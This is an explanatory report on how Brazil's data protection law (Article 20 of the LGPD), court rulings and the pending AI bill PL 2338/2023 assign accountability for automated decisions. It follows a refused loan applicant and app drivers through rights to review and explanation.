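# How Brazil's AI bill and data law assign accountability for automated decisions

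## What is law in Brazil today, and what is still a bill?

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person by processing personal data, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application. Brazil has one general rule in force on such decisions, Article 20 of its data protection law (Law 13.709 of 2018, known as the LGPD). It gives a person the right to request review of a decision based solely on automated processing. A much broader law on artificial intelligence exists only as a bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL), PL 2338/2023. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, but as of December 2026 the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, has not voted on it, so nobody can rely on it in court.

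A woman applies for a loan through her bank's app. A program that the bank bought from another company scores her, and the app turns her down within seconds. Accountability in her case involves four duties: explaining the refusal to her, correcting it if the data were wrong or the score unfair, compensating her if it caused her harm, and answering to a regulator with the power to investigate and punish. The bank is the obvious party to hold to all four, but the company that wrote the program may be the only one able to explain the score, and she has no contract with that company.

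### The layers of law

The 1988 Constitution is Brazil's highest law. Article 5 protects privacy and gives people a right to compensation when someone violates it. Since Constitutional Amendment 115 of 2022, it also lists the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. The amendment reserved lawmaking on data protection to the federal level, so Brazil has no patchwork of state privacy statutes like that of the United States.

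Three federal statutes below the Constitution contain most of the relevant rules. The LGPD, in force since 2020, covers both companies and public bodies, with exceptions for fields such as public security and national defence. The Consumer Defence Code, Law 8.078 of 1990, governs dealings between consumers and suppliers. The Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for federal statutes, has long held that the Code applies to banks, so the woman who was refused a loan can invoke it. The Civil Code, Law 10.406 of 2002, contains the general rules on compensation for harm, which matter most when the injured person is not a consumer.

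Agencies then write the detailed rules. The ANPD, Brazil's data protection regulator, writes them under the LGPD, and the Central Bank writes them for banks. These rules can fill in a statute but cannot create a duty that has no basis in one. For example, the ANPD can regulate how a review under Article 20 of the LGPD should work, but it cannot use that law to impose duties on the use of an AI system that processes no personal data. This is one of the gaps the AI bill would close.

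According to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026), Congress had still not passed a general AI law in July 2026, but companies already had to adapt to strict demands from the Superior Electoral Court for that year's campaigns.

### Who holds which role

Article 5 of the LGPD, which is in force, defines the data subject, the controller and the processor. Article 4 of the Senate text, the version of the AI bill that the Senate approved, defines the developer, the distributor and the deployer, but these definitions are not yet binding.

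| Role | Who it is | Status | In the refused loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data subject (*titular*) | The person whom the data concern | In force (LGPD) | The applicant |
| Controller (*controlador*) | Whoever decides how personal data are used | In force (LGPD) | The bank |
| Processor (*operador*) | Whoever handles the data on the controller's behalf | In force (LGPD) | A firm that scores applicants on the bank's instructions |
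| Developer (*desenvolvedor*) | Whoever builds an AI system, or commissions one, to market it or use it in its own service | Passed by the Senate only | The company that wrote the scoring program |
| Distributor (*distribuidor*) | Whoever supplies the system for someone else to operate | Passed by the Senate only | A reseller that licenses the program to banks |
| Deployer (*aplicador*) | Whoever uses the system in its own name or for its own benefit | Passed by the Senate only | The bank |

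The roles in the LGPD and the bill overlap but do not match exactly. The bank is a controller under the LGPD and would be a deployer under the bill. If the software company runs the scoring on its own servers for the bank, it is a processor today and would also be a developer under the bill. If it sells a finished program and never sees an applicant's data, it is neither controller nor processor for this loan, and the LGPD gives the applicant no claim against it over the refusal. It may still be a controller for any personal data it used to build the program. The Senate text would give that company duties as a developer.

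The word *operador* is confusing in older commentary because it means processor in the LGPD, but the first version of the AI bill, from 2023, used it for whoever uses an AI system. The Senate text replaced it with *aplicador*.

### From PL 21/2020 to the Senate vote

The AI bill is the second attempt at an AI law. The first, PL 21/2020, was introduced by a deputy, Eduardo Bismarck, and passed the Chamber by a wide margin in September 2021. It was short and consisted largely of principles, and the Senate did not vote on it. Instead, in February 2022, the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a commission of 18 jurists to draft a fuller bill. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur. The commission delivered its draft, with a report of more than 900 pages, in December 2022, and Pacheco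 introduced the draft under his own name in May 2023 as PL 2338/2023. It gave rights to people affected by AI systems, sorted systems by risk and set rules on liability for harm.

A temporary Senate committee on AI then worked on it for more than a year. Senator Eduardo Gomes was the rapporteur, the member who writes the opinion on which colleagues vote. In the Senate's official log, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the amendment numbers had reached 198 by 3 December 2024, which gives an idea of how contested the wording was. Gomes presented revised opinions in July, on 28 November, on 3 December and again on 5 December, the day the committee approved a complete substitute for the 2023 text. The full Senate agreed to treat the bill as urgent that same day.

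The Senate passed the bill five days later. Senators had filed another 45 amendments for the floor. One senator withdrew their own 14, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. According to the log, four senators opposed the bill: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The vote also archived seven other bills, including PL 21/2020, which the Chamber had passed in 2021. The Senate text replaced the entire 2023 text, so article numbers in commentary from 2023 and much of 2024 often refer to the wrong provision.

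The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025 under Article 65 of the Constitution, which sets out how the second house reviews what the first has passed. If the Chamber approves the Senate text unchanged, it goes to the president of the Republic, who can sign it or veto all or part of it. If the Chamber rejects it, the bill fails. If the Chamber amends it, it returns to the Senate, which can accept or refuse the Chamber's changes but cannot write new ones. The Senate therefore makes the final decision in Congress on any amended version, which explains much of what happened in 2026.

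### The Chamber's committee

The Chamber sent the bill to a special committee chaired by Luísa Canziani, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba, as rapporteur. Canziani had been rapporteur of PL 21/2020, an earlier AI bill, when the Chamber passed it. The committee's work plan, Câmara dos Deputados' *Comissão Especial destinada a proferir parecer ao PL 2338/2023 (Inteligência Artificial)* (2025), scheduled hearings until September, then regional and international seminars, an opinion from Ribeiro by 25 November 2025, and a committee debate and vote before the end of that year. The committee held the hearings, but Ribeiro missed the November deadline and the committee did not hold the planned vote.

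The Chamber of Deputies' special committee on AI held 12 hearings between May and September 2025, the first an internal session on the work plan. Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025), in *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, followed all of them for Data Privacy Brasil, a research and training organisation, and sorted the outside speakers by sector. Business supplied 33.1% of the speakers, government 27.7%, civil society 21.6%, and universities and technical bodies 15%. The mix varied by topic. Government speakers made up 57.1% of the session on how to organise the regulators, business speakers two thirds of the one on competitiveness, and civil society speakers 80% of the second session on generative AI and copyright. These shares are a rough guide to influence at best, because Rodrigues and colleagues counted each speaker under a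 single sector and did not examine whether the groups that appeared as civil society were independent of companies.

Business speakers mostly asked for flexible duties and a safe harbour, a presumption that a firm complies with the law if it follows recognised technical standards. Rights groups wanted enforceable protections and held that Congress may not trade away fundamental rights for innovation. Speakers from public bodies asked for rules that a small municipality could also meet. The federal government backs a national system of regulators and sent Congress a companion bill in 2025 to set it up.

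### Where the bill stands in December 2026

In early June 2026, the Speaker of the Chamber, Hugo Motta, told reporters that he would work for a committee vote by 9 June and a floor vote by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reports three reasons: Ribeiro had not finished his opinion, other business was blocking the floor's agenda, and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate. The Chamber needed those talks because, under Article 65, the Senate could restore its own text if the Chamber rewrote the bill without a deal. By mid-July, Startupi was reporting that Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections.

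On 1 October, three days before the first round of voting, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described the bill as still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it. On 28 October, after the elections, Motta named the votes he wanted before the end of the year. Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta quer votar sistema distrital misto e regras para redes sociais* lists a new electoral system and rules for campaigning on social media, but not the AI bill.

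Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in November. In a speech on 11 November, he argued that ordinary legislation cannot keep pace with the technology, that the rules need flexible mechanisms for frequent updating, and that people must not hand over their own responsibilities to machines (Borges, 2026, *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*). On 3 December he was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a panel on the legal side of AI, according to PB Agora's *Nos EUA, Aguinaldo Ribeiro defende Brasil como referência no cenário global* (2026). Neither account mentions a finished opinion.

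Some campaigners expect a weaker bill from him. In *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, Prado (2026) quotes a director of Sleeping Giants Brasil, a group that campaigns against disinformation and for platform regulation, who accuses Ribeiro of stripping AI regulation of its substance. Prado writes mainly about a different bill, on competition in digital markets, and infers Ribeiro's intentions from his other activities, including his work on tax breaks for data centres and a publicly funded trip to Google, Meta and Microsoft. The accusation can't be tested without a published text.

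Other public statements from 2026 are no more useful for predicting what the Chamber will do. *Especialistas defendem equilíbrio na regulação da IA no Brasil* (Macario, 2026) reported in August that participants at Febraban Tech, the banking industry's technology fair, asked for rules that reconcile innovation, legal certainty, data protection and risk management. Probably no one in the debate would oppose those goals.

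Meanwhile, the Chamber's standing committee on science and technology has approved two narrower bills. One, approved in June 2026, covers the rights of consumers who deal with AI and includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The other, PL 6706/25, would amend Brazil's 2014 internet law so that data protection rules also cover the data AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. Neither is law yet, so neither gives the woman with the refused loan any new rights.

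The current Chamber's ordinary session ends on 22 December 2026, and newly elected deputies take office on 1 February 2027. Article 105 of the Chamber's internal rules archives many unfinished bills at the end of a legislature but exempts those that came from the Senate, so PL 2338/2023 will survive. The special committee is temporary and will end with the legislature, as will Ribeiro's appointment. The next Speaker will have to create a new committee or take the bill straight to the floor with a rapporteur of the Speaker's choosing, who need not keep anything Ribeiro has drafted. *Relator quer votar regulamentação das big techs ainda neste ano* (Grandi, 2026) describes the incoming Congress as having an opposition majority.

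## What can a person demand under Article 20 of the data protection law?

The AI bill is still in the Chamber, so the woman whose bank refused her a loan through its app has to rely on existing law, mainly Article 20 of the LGPD and, in addition, older credit rules. Under these rules, she can ask the bank to review the refusal and explain how it made the decision. They do not entitle her to the loan, and since a presidential veto in 2019 the statute has not required a person to carry out the review.

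### The text, phrase by phrase

The main paragraph of Article 20 lets a data subject request review of decisions that affect their interests and were taken "solely on the basis of automated processing of personal data", according to the English translation in lgpd-brazil.info's *Right to Review Decisions Based on Automated Processing of Personal Data*. These include decisions that define a person's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality.

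The word "solely" (*unicamente*) narrows the right most. If a bank's program rejects an application and no employee takes part, the article applies. If the program recommends rejection and an employee makes the final decision, the article does not apply, at least on its ordinary reading. *Contribuições e limites da Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados* (Almada and Maranhão, 2023) treats this as one of two basic limits on the right. The other is that the right belongs to the individual, so it is poorly suited to discrimination that shows up only across thousands of decisions. According to the paper, the right also does not cover systems that produce no decision, such as those that choose which news to show on a social network.

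"Affecting interests" is much wider. The text does not require the effect to be serious, and Almada and Maranhão read it as covering any interest that the law recognises. The European Union's equivalent requires a legal or similarly significant effect. A refused loan clearly qualifies under the Brazilian text, and a cancelled discount might too if the customer had a legal interest in it.

Article 20 gives a person the right to request a review after an automated decision has been made. It does not forbid the bank from letting a program decide, and Almada and Maranhão infer that it implicitly permits this, provided the bank has one of the legal grounds for using personal data listed elsewhere in the LGPD. Credit protection is one of those grounds, so the bank does not need the applicant's consent.

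Review also differs from correction, which Article 18 of the LGPD covers. If the bank's file understates her income, she can have the figure corrected. If every figure is right but she thinks the refusal is unreasonable, correction doesn't help her, because a refusal can't be true or false the way a figure can. Review lets her challenge the refusal and the process behind it, though the bank may still reach the same decision. Article 20 sets no deadline for a review, lists no required steps and doesn't specify when the bank must change its decision.

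The first numbered paragraph also requires the controller, on request, to give the data subject clear and adequate information on the criteria and procedures behind an automated decision. This duty falls on the bank even if another company wrote the program, so a bank that buys a scoring tool without securing the right to know how it works may be unable to comply. The wording leaves open how specific the answer must be. "We consider income, payment history and existing debts" describes criteria, but it doesn't tell the applicant which of them led to her rejection. A specific answer can also be hard to produce. Almada and Maranhão give the example of a credit model that weighs hundreds of variables, where even an expert may be unable to tell which one led to the rejection. Techniques for explaining such models exist, but research has found limits to how well these explanations can replace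 direct analysis of the system.

This duty does not extend to commercial and industrial secrets, so a bank can refuse to disclose its formula. If a controller withholds information on grounds of secrecy, the ANPD may, under the second numbered paragraph, audit the processing for discriminatory aspects. The audit is optional, so the applicant cannot force one. It also covers only discrimination. If the program confuses applicants who share a name, which is a serious defect but not discrimination, the ANPD would have to use its general powers of inspection to pursue it. Even if the ANPD does carry out an audit, the paragraph doesn't require anyone to give the applicant the explanation she asked for.

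### How the human reviewer disappeared

The LGPD that President Michel Temer signed on 14 August 2018 gave people a right to have automated decisions reviewed "by a natural person", meaning a human being. On 27 December, days before he left office, Temer issued Provisional Measure 869, which created the ANPD and deleted those words from Article 20. A provisional measure takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress turns it into a statute.

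Congress did so in 2019 and put the human reviewer back in a third numbered paragraph. It would have required a natural person to conduct the review, under ANPD rules that took account of the organisation's nature and size or the volume of its processing. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph when he signed most of the bill as Law 13.853 on 8 July 2019. The law gave Article 20 its present wording (Câmara dos Deputados, 2019).

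Bolsonaro explained the veto in Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019). He argued that opening every solely automated decision to human review would make many companies' business plans unviable, especially those of start-ups. He also argued that it would disturb credit-risk analysis, reducing the supply of credit and worsening its price, with effects on inflation and monetary policy. The ministries of the economy and of science, the federal comptroller's office and the Central Bank had recommended the veto.

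The argument about cost has some force, because the right is broad and a large lender makes many decisions. But a review happens only when someone asks for one, and the message contains no estimate of how many people would ask or what each review would cost. Having bank employees reread some rejected applications is also unlikely to affect inflation. Bolsonaro didn't address the clause that told the ANPD to consider an organisation's size, which was meant to ease the burden on the start-ups he was worried about.

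Congress could still override the veto. The voting record for 28 August 2019, Congresso Nacional's *Veto Parcial nº 24, de 2019* (2019), shows that the human-review paragraph was set aside for a separate vote. On 2 October, Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company, reported in *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019) that the veto stood. An override needs an absolute majority in each house, at least 257 deputies and 41 senators, regardless of attendance. According to Almada and Maranhão, most of those who voted in each house wanted to restore the human reviewer, but they fell short of that requirement.

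The LGPD took effect only in 2020, so nobody ever had the chance to use the human review that the 2018 text promised.

### Does a review still need a person?

After the vote, Article 20 contained a right to "review" but did not specify who or what must perform it. Silva and Silva's *A visão dos tribunais sobre a revisão das decisões automatizadas* identifies this omission as a problem in its own right. There are two competing interpretations of the article on this point.

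On the first reading, another program can carry out the review. Serpro told its readers this on the night of the vote. Almada and Maranhão also conclude from the history that the legislature rejected a right to specifically human review, and this is the natural interpretation. The statute included that right until the president vetoed it, and Congress tried and failed to restore it. A court that read the right back into the statute would be reversing the veto.

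However, the veto is weak evidence that legislators thought a machine should review a machine's decision. Congress wrote human review into the law twice, and most of those who voted on the veto supported human review. The president's objection stood because the threshold for overriding it was high. The veto also only removed an obligation, without defining what the remaining text requires.

This reading also has a practical limit. If the bank runs the same program on the same data, it will normally get the same score, and it is hard to call that a useful review. An automated check has to be able to reach a different result, for example by using corrected data, applying a second model or looking for known faults. Such a check would help an applicant whose income was recorded wrongly, but it would do less for one who objects to a criterion, such as marking people down for living in a poor neighbourhood,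 because somebody has to decide whether the objection is a good one. This limit matters less than it did in 2019, because language models can now read a written complaint and respond to its arguments, but a bank would still have to decide in advance which arguments may change the outcome.

The second reading bases human review on the Constitution and the LGPD's principles. Article 5 of the Constitution guarantees people in judicial and administrative proceedings the right to answer claims against them and defend themselves. Brazilian courts also apply such rights between private parties. In 2005 the Supreme Federal Court, the country's constitutional court, held that an association of composers could not expel a member without letting him defend himself. The LGPD adds principles of transparency, prevention of harm, non-discrimination and accountability. On this reading, these rights and principles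 together require someone with the power to change a decision to listen to the person it harms.

This works well where an organisation accuses someone of something, as when a platform expels a driver for fraud. It is harder to apply to a loan, because the bank accuses the applicant of nothing and she has no general right to credit. The LGPD's principles also do not mention a human reviewer, so a judge has to infer that requirement. The Constitution already lets her take the dispute to a human judge if the bank's own review fails her, though suing over a small loan will seldom be worth her time.

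Sardinha, who studied the right to explanation and review, writes that unfair and discriminatory decisions may persist without a duty to provide a human reviewer, but that the duty can also discourage digital businesses to some extent. A reviewer who shares the model's biases is no improvement, but requiring the reviewer to write down a reason at least gives a court something to examine.

The first reading better describes the statute as it stands. The applicant can ask for a human reviewer, and the bank may agree, but if it refuses and she sues, her case depends on constitutional arguments and on which judge hears it. The ANPD could reduce this uncertainty by regulation.

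### Credit rules older than the LGPD

Credit applicants had a right to review before the LGPD existed. The Positive Credit Registry law, Law 12.414 of 2011, governs databases that record the payments people make on time. Since an amendment in 2019, these databases have enrolled people automatically, and anyone can opt out. Article 5 of that law lets a registered person know the main elements and criteria of the risk analysis, subject to business secrecy, and ask whoever consulted the database to review a decision made solely by automated means. If the woman's bank checked such a registry before refusing her, she can invoke this right alongside Article 20. The 2011 law never specified a human reviewer, so the veto did not affect it.

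In November 2014 the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) decided an appeal (REsp 1.419.697) brought by Boa Vista, a credit bureau, against a consumer who had sued over his score. The court used its procedure for repetitive appeals, in which one ruling settles a question that many pending cases share. It held that credit scoring is lawful and needs no consent, and that a company may keep its formula secret but must tell consumers who ask where the data came from and what personal information went into the score. The consumer lost because the lower courts had not found that any lender had refused him credit because of the score. The court also held that a company may owe compensation if it uses excessive or sensitive information, or if wrong or outdated data lead to an improper refusal of credit.

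In 2015 the court summarized this in Súmula 550, one of the short numbered statements that record its settled case law. It classes a credit score as a statistical method, not a database. This classification allows scoring without the consumer's consent, but the consumer has the right to ask for clarification.

A further repetitive ruling, in February 2016, made it harder for consumers to sue for the information behind a score. They must first show that they asked the scoring company for it, or at least tried to, and gave the company a reasonable time to answer. They must also show that they were refused because of the score. Someone whom an app turned down in seconds, without giving a reason, will struggle to prove this.

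These rules let the applicant learn which facts about her counted toward the score and where they came from, but not the weights or the cut-off below which the bank rejects her. The LGPD's duty to explain "criteria and procedures" goes somewhat further on paper, but secrecy limits it too.

The STJ (2024) has since held that, under both the 2011 law and the LGPD, a credit database may open a file on someone's payments without consent. The database can share the person's score freely, but it needs their specific authorisation to share the detailed credit history. It is disputed whether improper sharing alone entitles a consumer to compensation, and a later STJ ruling (2025) requires proof of harm.

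### The driver and the ride-hailing app

The STJ's Third Panel issued the court's leading decision on Article 20, REsp 2.135.783, on 18 June 2024. *O descredenciamento sumário de motoristas de aplicativo* (Velloso and Souza, 2025) describes the case. A man in Brasília sued the ride-hailing company 99 after it abruptly and unilaterally removed his driver profile. He wanted the profile back, with compensation. He also claimed that he had never driven for 99 and that someone had used his data to open a false profile, but the lower courts had found against him, and the STJ does not re-examine facts in this type of appeal.

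Those courts had treated the matter as a contract dispute. In their view, the terms of use let 99 remove a driver who broke them, so removing him was the ordinary exercise of a right, and the company did not have to hear him first.

The Third Panel agreed that the relationship was civil and commercial, not one of employment or consumption. Justice Nancy Andrighi, who wrote the opinion, cited figures from the national statistics institute showing that 1.5 million people worked through service apps in 2022 and that 97.3% of drivers who carried passengers reported a high degree of dependence on the platforms. She concluded that a platform should not be able to end someone's livelihood without telling them the accusation or letting them answer it. The panel also applied the LGPD. The information that leads to a removal, including passenger complaints, is personal data, so the driver can demand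 review under Article 20 of an automated decision that defines his professional profile, and the platform must tell him why it removed him.

When the platform hears the driver depends on how serious the accusation is. For conduct such as harassment, racism, theft or assault, it may suspend him at once and hear him afterwards. In all cases, once he has had a chance to defend himself, the platform may remove him if it confirms the breach, and he can still go to court.

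The panel still ruled against him, finding that 99 had told him its reasons when he contacted it and that he had been able to defend himself as far as possible.

The ruling establishes that Article 20 applies to platform work and that the platform owes the driver reasons and a chance to reply. But it came from a single panel in an ordinary appeal, so it does not bind lower courts the way the 2014 scoring decision does. It also doesn't settle whether a person must conduct the review, and it allows the driver's defence to take place after he has already lost his income.

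Uber's terms, as Velloso and Souza quote them, let a driver request a review only in certain cases, bar him from taking rides while it is pending, and leave the final decision to Uber alone. Such a review costs a company little, and courts now tend to look for it as a defence. Velloso and Souza consider a removal legitimate only if the driver has had a chance to respond, and they object to clauses that let any breach, however small, end the contract.

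State courts were divided before the ruling. Velloso and Souza found that some judgments from January 2022 to January 2024 required notice and a chance of defence even where the contract waived them, while others enforced the contract. In September 2023 the Rio de Janeiro state court agreed to settle the question for its own judges, but it had not done so when Velloso and Souza wrote.

### What courts did in 2025 and 2026

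The split has continued since the STJ's decision. *Painel LGPD nos Tribunais* (Silva, Costa and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 24,000 rulings from October 2024 to October 2025 and analysed the 5,555 that cited specific articles of the LGPD and discussed data protection in some depth. The right to review automated decisions came up in 230 of these, more than any other data subject right. About 65% of those cases were in state courts and 34% in labour courts, mostly at first instance.

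The rulings concern three main kinds of dispute: drivers and couriers whom an app has blocked, people who have lost social media or online shop accounts, and consumers with complaints about credit scores. In the first two, judges often rely directly on Article 20 to demand reasons and a review. In the 94 credit cases, most of which are about entries on debt negotiation sites or the sale of data, judges cite Article 20 in passing and decide on other grounds, chiefly the rights of access, correction and deletion in Article 18. This is discouraging for the woman with the refused loan, because Article 20 seldom decides credit cases.

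Courts also disagree about what a blocked driver has to prove. Some hold that an automated block is unlawful if the driver got neither a chance to defend himself nor a human review, and order the platform to restore the account and pay compensation. Others reject the claim unless the driver can show that he formally asked the platform for a review before suing, a position that resembles the STJ's 2016 rule on credit scores. A written request is therefore useful even if the driver expects the company to ignore it.

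Silva and colleagues describe a case similar to the loan. A woman booked a rental car online and received a confirmation, but the agency turned her away at the counter because of an "internal data analysis". When she asked what that meant, the company answered that the LGPD prevented it from telling her. In September 2025 a judge in Ribeirão das Neves, in the state of Minas Gerais, ruled that the LGPD gives people a right to the criteria behind a decision and that a company cannot use the law to withhold them. The judge awarded compensation for both the lack of transparency and the failure to review the decision.

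In August 2025 a regional labour court went further than the STJ, whose panel had declined to recognise drivers as employees. It ruled that a driver deactivated by an app was an employee, and that his automated dismissal was incompatible with Article 20 because he had received neither adequate reasons nor a chance to respond.

The 2026 rulings favour the platforms. In July a reporting judge on a small-claims appeals panel of the São Paulo state court, the TJSP, voted to overturn an order that a platform restore a driver's account. The platform's records linked his licence to a second account, which it had flagged for document fraud and which had a photograph that did not match him. The driver said he knew nothing about the second account, but offered no concrete evidence that someone else had used his documents. The judge noted that the platform had informed him, accepted his request for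 an internal review and upheld its decision. The judge also cited the STJ's 2024 ruling in support.

The same month, the Bahia state court, the TJBA, unanimously reversed a judgment that had ordered Uber to reinstate a driver and pay him R$26,000 in lost earnings and R$10,000 for moral damage (distress and similar harm). Uber's records showed that the driver had cancelled 64% of the rides he accepted. Uber had warned him, and a specialised team reviewed his removal at his request. The court decided under the Civil Code and did not cite the LGPD. Silva and colleagues selected cases that name articles of the LGPD, so their sample would exclude a ruling like this one, and their figures probably overstate how much courts rely on the law in such disputes.

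Neither decision examined whether software alone had made the original choice. Both accepted the platform's own electronic records as proof, as did the Minas Gerais state court (TJMG) in another driver's case. That is understandable, since a relationship that exists entirely inside an app leaves few other records. But it means the platform supplies the evidence for its own decision, and a driver who can't see how the system produced a fraud flag has little evidence to challenge it with.

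### One click by an employee

The largest gap in Article 20 is that it covers only decisions made "solely" by automated processing. Suppose the bank has an employee look at a list of applications the program has rejected and press a button to confirm them all. In practice, the program still makes the choice, and the applicant is in the same position as before. Yet the bank can now argue that a person made the decision and that the applicant therefore has no right to a review or an explanation under Article 20.

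This creates an odd incentive, because brief human involvement at the start can remove the right to a review, while the review itself need not involve a human if the first reading of the veto is correct. The applicant may not even learn that a program made the decision, since Article 20 doesn't oblige the bank to tell her. Almada and Maranhão ask how anyone can request the review of an automated decision without knowing that there was one.

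There are decent arguments that a token click should not count as human involvement. The LGPD requires good faith in all processing of personal data, and an employee who has no time, information or authority to disagree with the program has not decided anything. Almada and Maranhão favour a broad reading of what makes a decision automated, though they admit that it can be hard in practice to say when a human is involved. The word "solely" must still exclude some decisions, or every decision made with the help of a computer would qualify. A loan officer who reads the file and sometimes overrules the score is making the decision herself. The bank's systems hold the evidence that distinguishes her from the employee who only clicks: how long each case takes, how often the result departs from the recommendation and what the person can see on the screen. The STJ's 2024 ruling set no test for telling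 them apart.

Another argument does not depend on the employee's click. Article 20 expressly includes decisions that define a person's credit profile, so the score itself can count as a decision. Almada and Maranhão give the example of a human who uses an individual score to decide on credit, where the applicant could still have the score reviewed and the model behind it explained. The European Union's highest court took a comparable view of credit scores in 2023. This argument is probably the applicant's strongest if an employee confirmed her refusal, because it follows from the article's wording. It would help less where the software produces no profile, as with a program that flags a single transaction as suspicious.

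The older credit rules turn out to be useful here, since some of them do not depend on full automation.

| What she can ask for | Rule in force | If an employee confirmed the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the decision | LGPD, Article 20 | Doubtful, unless the score itself counts as the decision or the click as empty |
| Criteria and procedures behind the decision | LGPD, Article 20 | Doubtful, for the same reason |
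| Review by a lender that consulted a payment database | Law 12.414, Article 5 | Doubtful, because the decision must be exclusively automated |
| Main elements and criteria of the risk analysis | Law 12.414, Article 5 | Still available |
| Personal information used in the score, and its sources | Súmula 550 | Still available |
| Access to her data and correction of errors | LGPD, Article 18 | Still available |

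What survives a click is information and correction. The right to have someone reconsider the refusal is the part she may lose.

Almada and Maranhão also point to Articles 46 and 49 of the LGPD, which require anyone who processes personal data to design their systems to prevent harm. These duties apply to partly automated decisions too, so a bank that lets employees approve rejections in bulk could breach them. But they are general design duties, and a rejected applicant cannot use them to make the bank look at her application again.

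## How does the data protection agency propose to apply Article 20?

Article 20 doesn't specify how detailed the bank must be when it explains the refusal to the woman who applied for the loan, whether she loses her right to a review if an employee clicks to confirm the refusal, or whether a person must carry out the review. The ANPD can settle much of this by regulation. Its staff have been collecting opinions and drafting answers, but by the end of August 2026 its board had not adopted any of them.

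The agency has so far produced two main documents. In Technical Note 12/2025, the ANPD (2025) recorded what outsiders told it about AI and automated decisions. Its own proposals are in a draft regulation on data subjects' rights, which staff wrote in a separate project. The federal government's legal service, AGU (2025), summarised that draft in Legal Opinion 56/2025 and found no substantive illegality in it, but recommended changes to wording and deadlines.

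### The call for contributions

On 6 November 2024 the ANPD opened a public call with 15 questions, and it later extended the deadline from 5 December to 24 January 2025. The questions covered the LGPD's principles, the legal bases for using personal data in AI, data subjects' rights, and governance. In three questions directly about Article 20, the agency asked what makes a decision solely automated and which interests it can affect, when a human should review it, and what a company must explain or may keep secret.

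The agency received 124 responses, of which 70 came from people answering for an organisation that processes personal data. Individuals sent half, private companies 25%, third-sector organisations 22% and public institutions 3%. Trade associations have no separate category, so the business share may be higher than a quarter. One such association, Brasscom (2025), which represents technology companies, urged the agency to distinguish AI models from AI systems and other complex systems before regulating them. Some respondents asked the agency not to publish their submissions, citing trade secrets.

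Staff signed the note on 3 April 2025, and the agency published it on 15 May, according to *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions* (Furtado, 2025). The staff sorted the answers to each question into points of agreement and disagreement but seldom counted how many respondents held a view, so a "consensus" in the note may be a strong majority or just a few similar submissions. Under the agency's rules, a call of this kind does not represent its final position. The closest the staff came to a view of their own on Article 20 was a remark that its application should depend on context and balance people's rights against innovation.

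### When is a decision solely automated?

Respondents broadly agreed that a decision falls outside Article 20 only if human participation in it is significant. Merely endorsing the program's result does not count, and the person must be able to consider all the available inputs and outputs. On this view, an employee who confirms a list of rejections with one click has not participated significantly.

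Respondents disagreed about whether Article 20 covers the intermediate stages of a decision. Two wanted it to cover intermediate decisions that influence later ones, with the controller responsible for identifying them. Others replied that an intermediate step has no effect on anyone, and one argued that a result feeding into a broader assessment is not an automated decision. If the agency took that last view, a credit score that a loan officer consults would fall outside the article, and the applicant would lose her best argument for having it reviewed. Respondents also disagreed about generative AI. A bank that lets a language model approve or reject applications has automated a decision, but some respondents overlooked such uses and said that a model that predicts the next word makes no decision.

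The staff's draft regulation defines "automated decisions" separately from decisions "solely" based on automated processing, and allows a company to refuse a review if it proves substantial human intervention. This would help the applicant considerably, because the bank would have to produce evidence, such as the time its employee spent on her file, instead of just asserting that a person was involved. The ANPD would still need to specify what "substantial" means, because a bank could otherwise set a minimum reading time and call that enough.

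### Which effects matter?

Many respondents accepted that Article 20 applies when someone's rights are threatened, even if no violation has occurred. Some wanted to limit review to high-risk decisions with legal or similar effects, while others pointed out that the LGPD contains no such limit. Respondents disagreed particularly about targeted advertising, since a right to review every ad choice would be costly and of little use to most people.

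The draft is narrower than the law because it grants a review only where a decision "significantly" affects a person's interests or rights, a word that Article 20 does not contain. A refused loan would qualify under either text, but the extra word could exclude a lost discount or a slightly worse credit limit. The restriction is reasonable in practice, because it would let companies concentrate on the complaints that matter most, but the legal case for it is weaker. A regulation ranks below a statute and should not take away part of a right that Congress granted, so a person with a minor complaint could ask a court to disregard the restriction.

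### Explanations and trade secrets

Most respondents agreed that an explanation should be in plain language and that its main purpose is to let people contest a decision. They said people need to understand the reasons for a decision, not necessarily the technical workings. Some thought it enough to disclose what data a company collects and why it processes them automatically, while others wanted complete information. The more limited disclosure would do little to help the loan applicant, who probably knows that the bank looked at her income and debts.

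Respondents also recognised a need to protect trade secrets but disagreed on what counts as one. Some included the method of processing and any strategic information, which could cover almost everything an applicant would want to know. Others warned that detailed explanations would help people manipulate the system. This is a real concern for fraud detection, but less so for a criterion such as a history of late payments, which an applicant can improve only by paying on time. Some suggested audits to check claims of secrecy.

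The draft would give a company 15 days to answer a request for an explanation. The answer would have to cover how the system works, the data and criteria it uses, its risks and the stages of the decision. A company that refused would have to give its reasons in writing and could not rely on a generic appeal to trade secrecy. The list does not include the factor that decided the individual case, so a bank might try to comply by giving every applicant the same general description.

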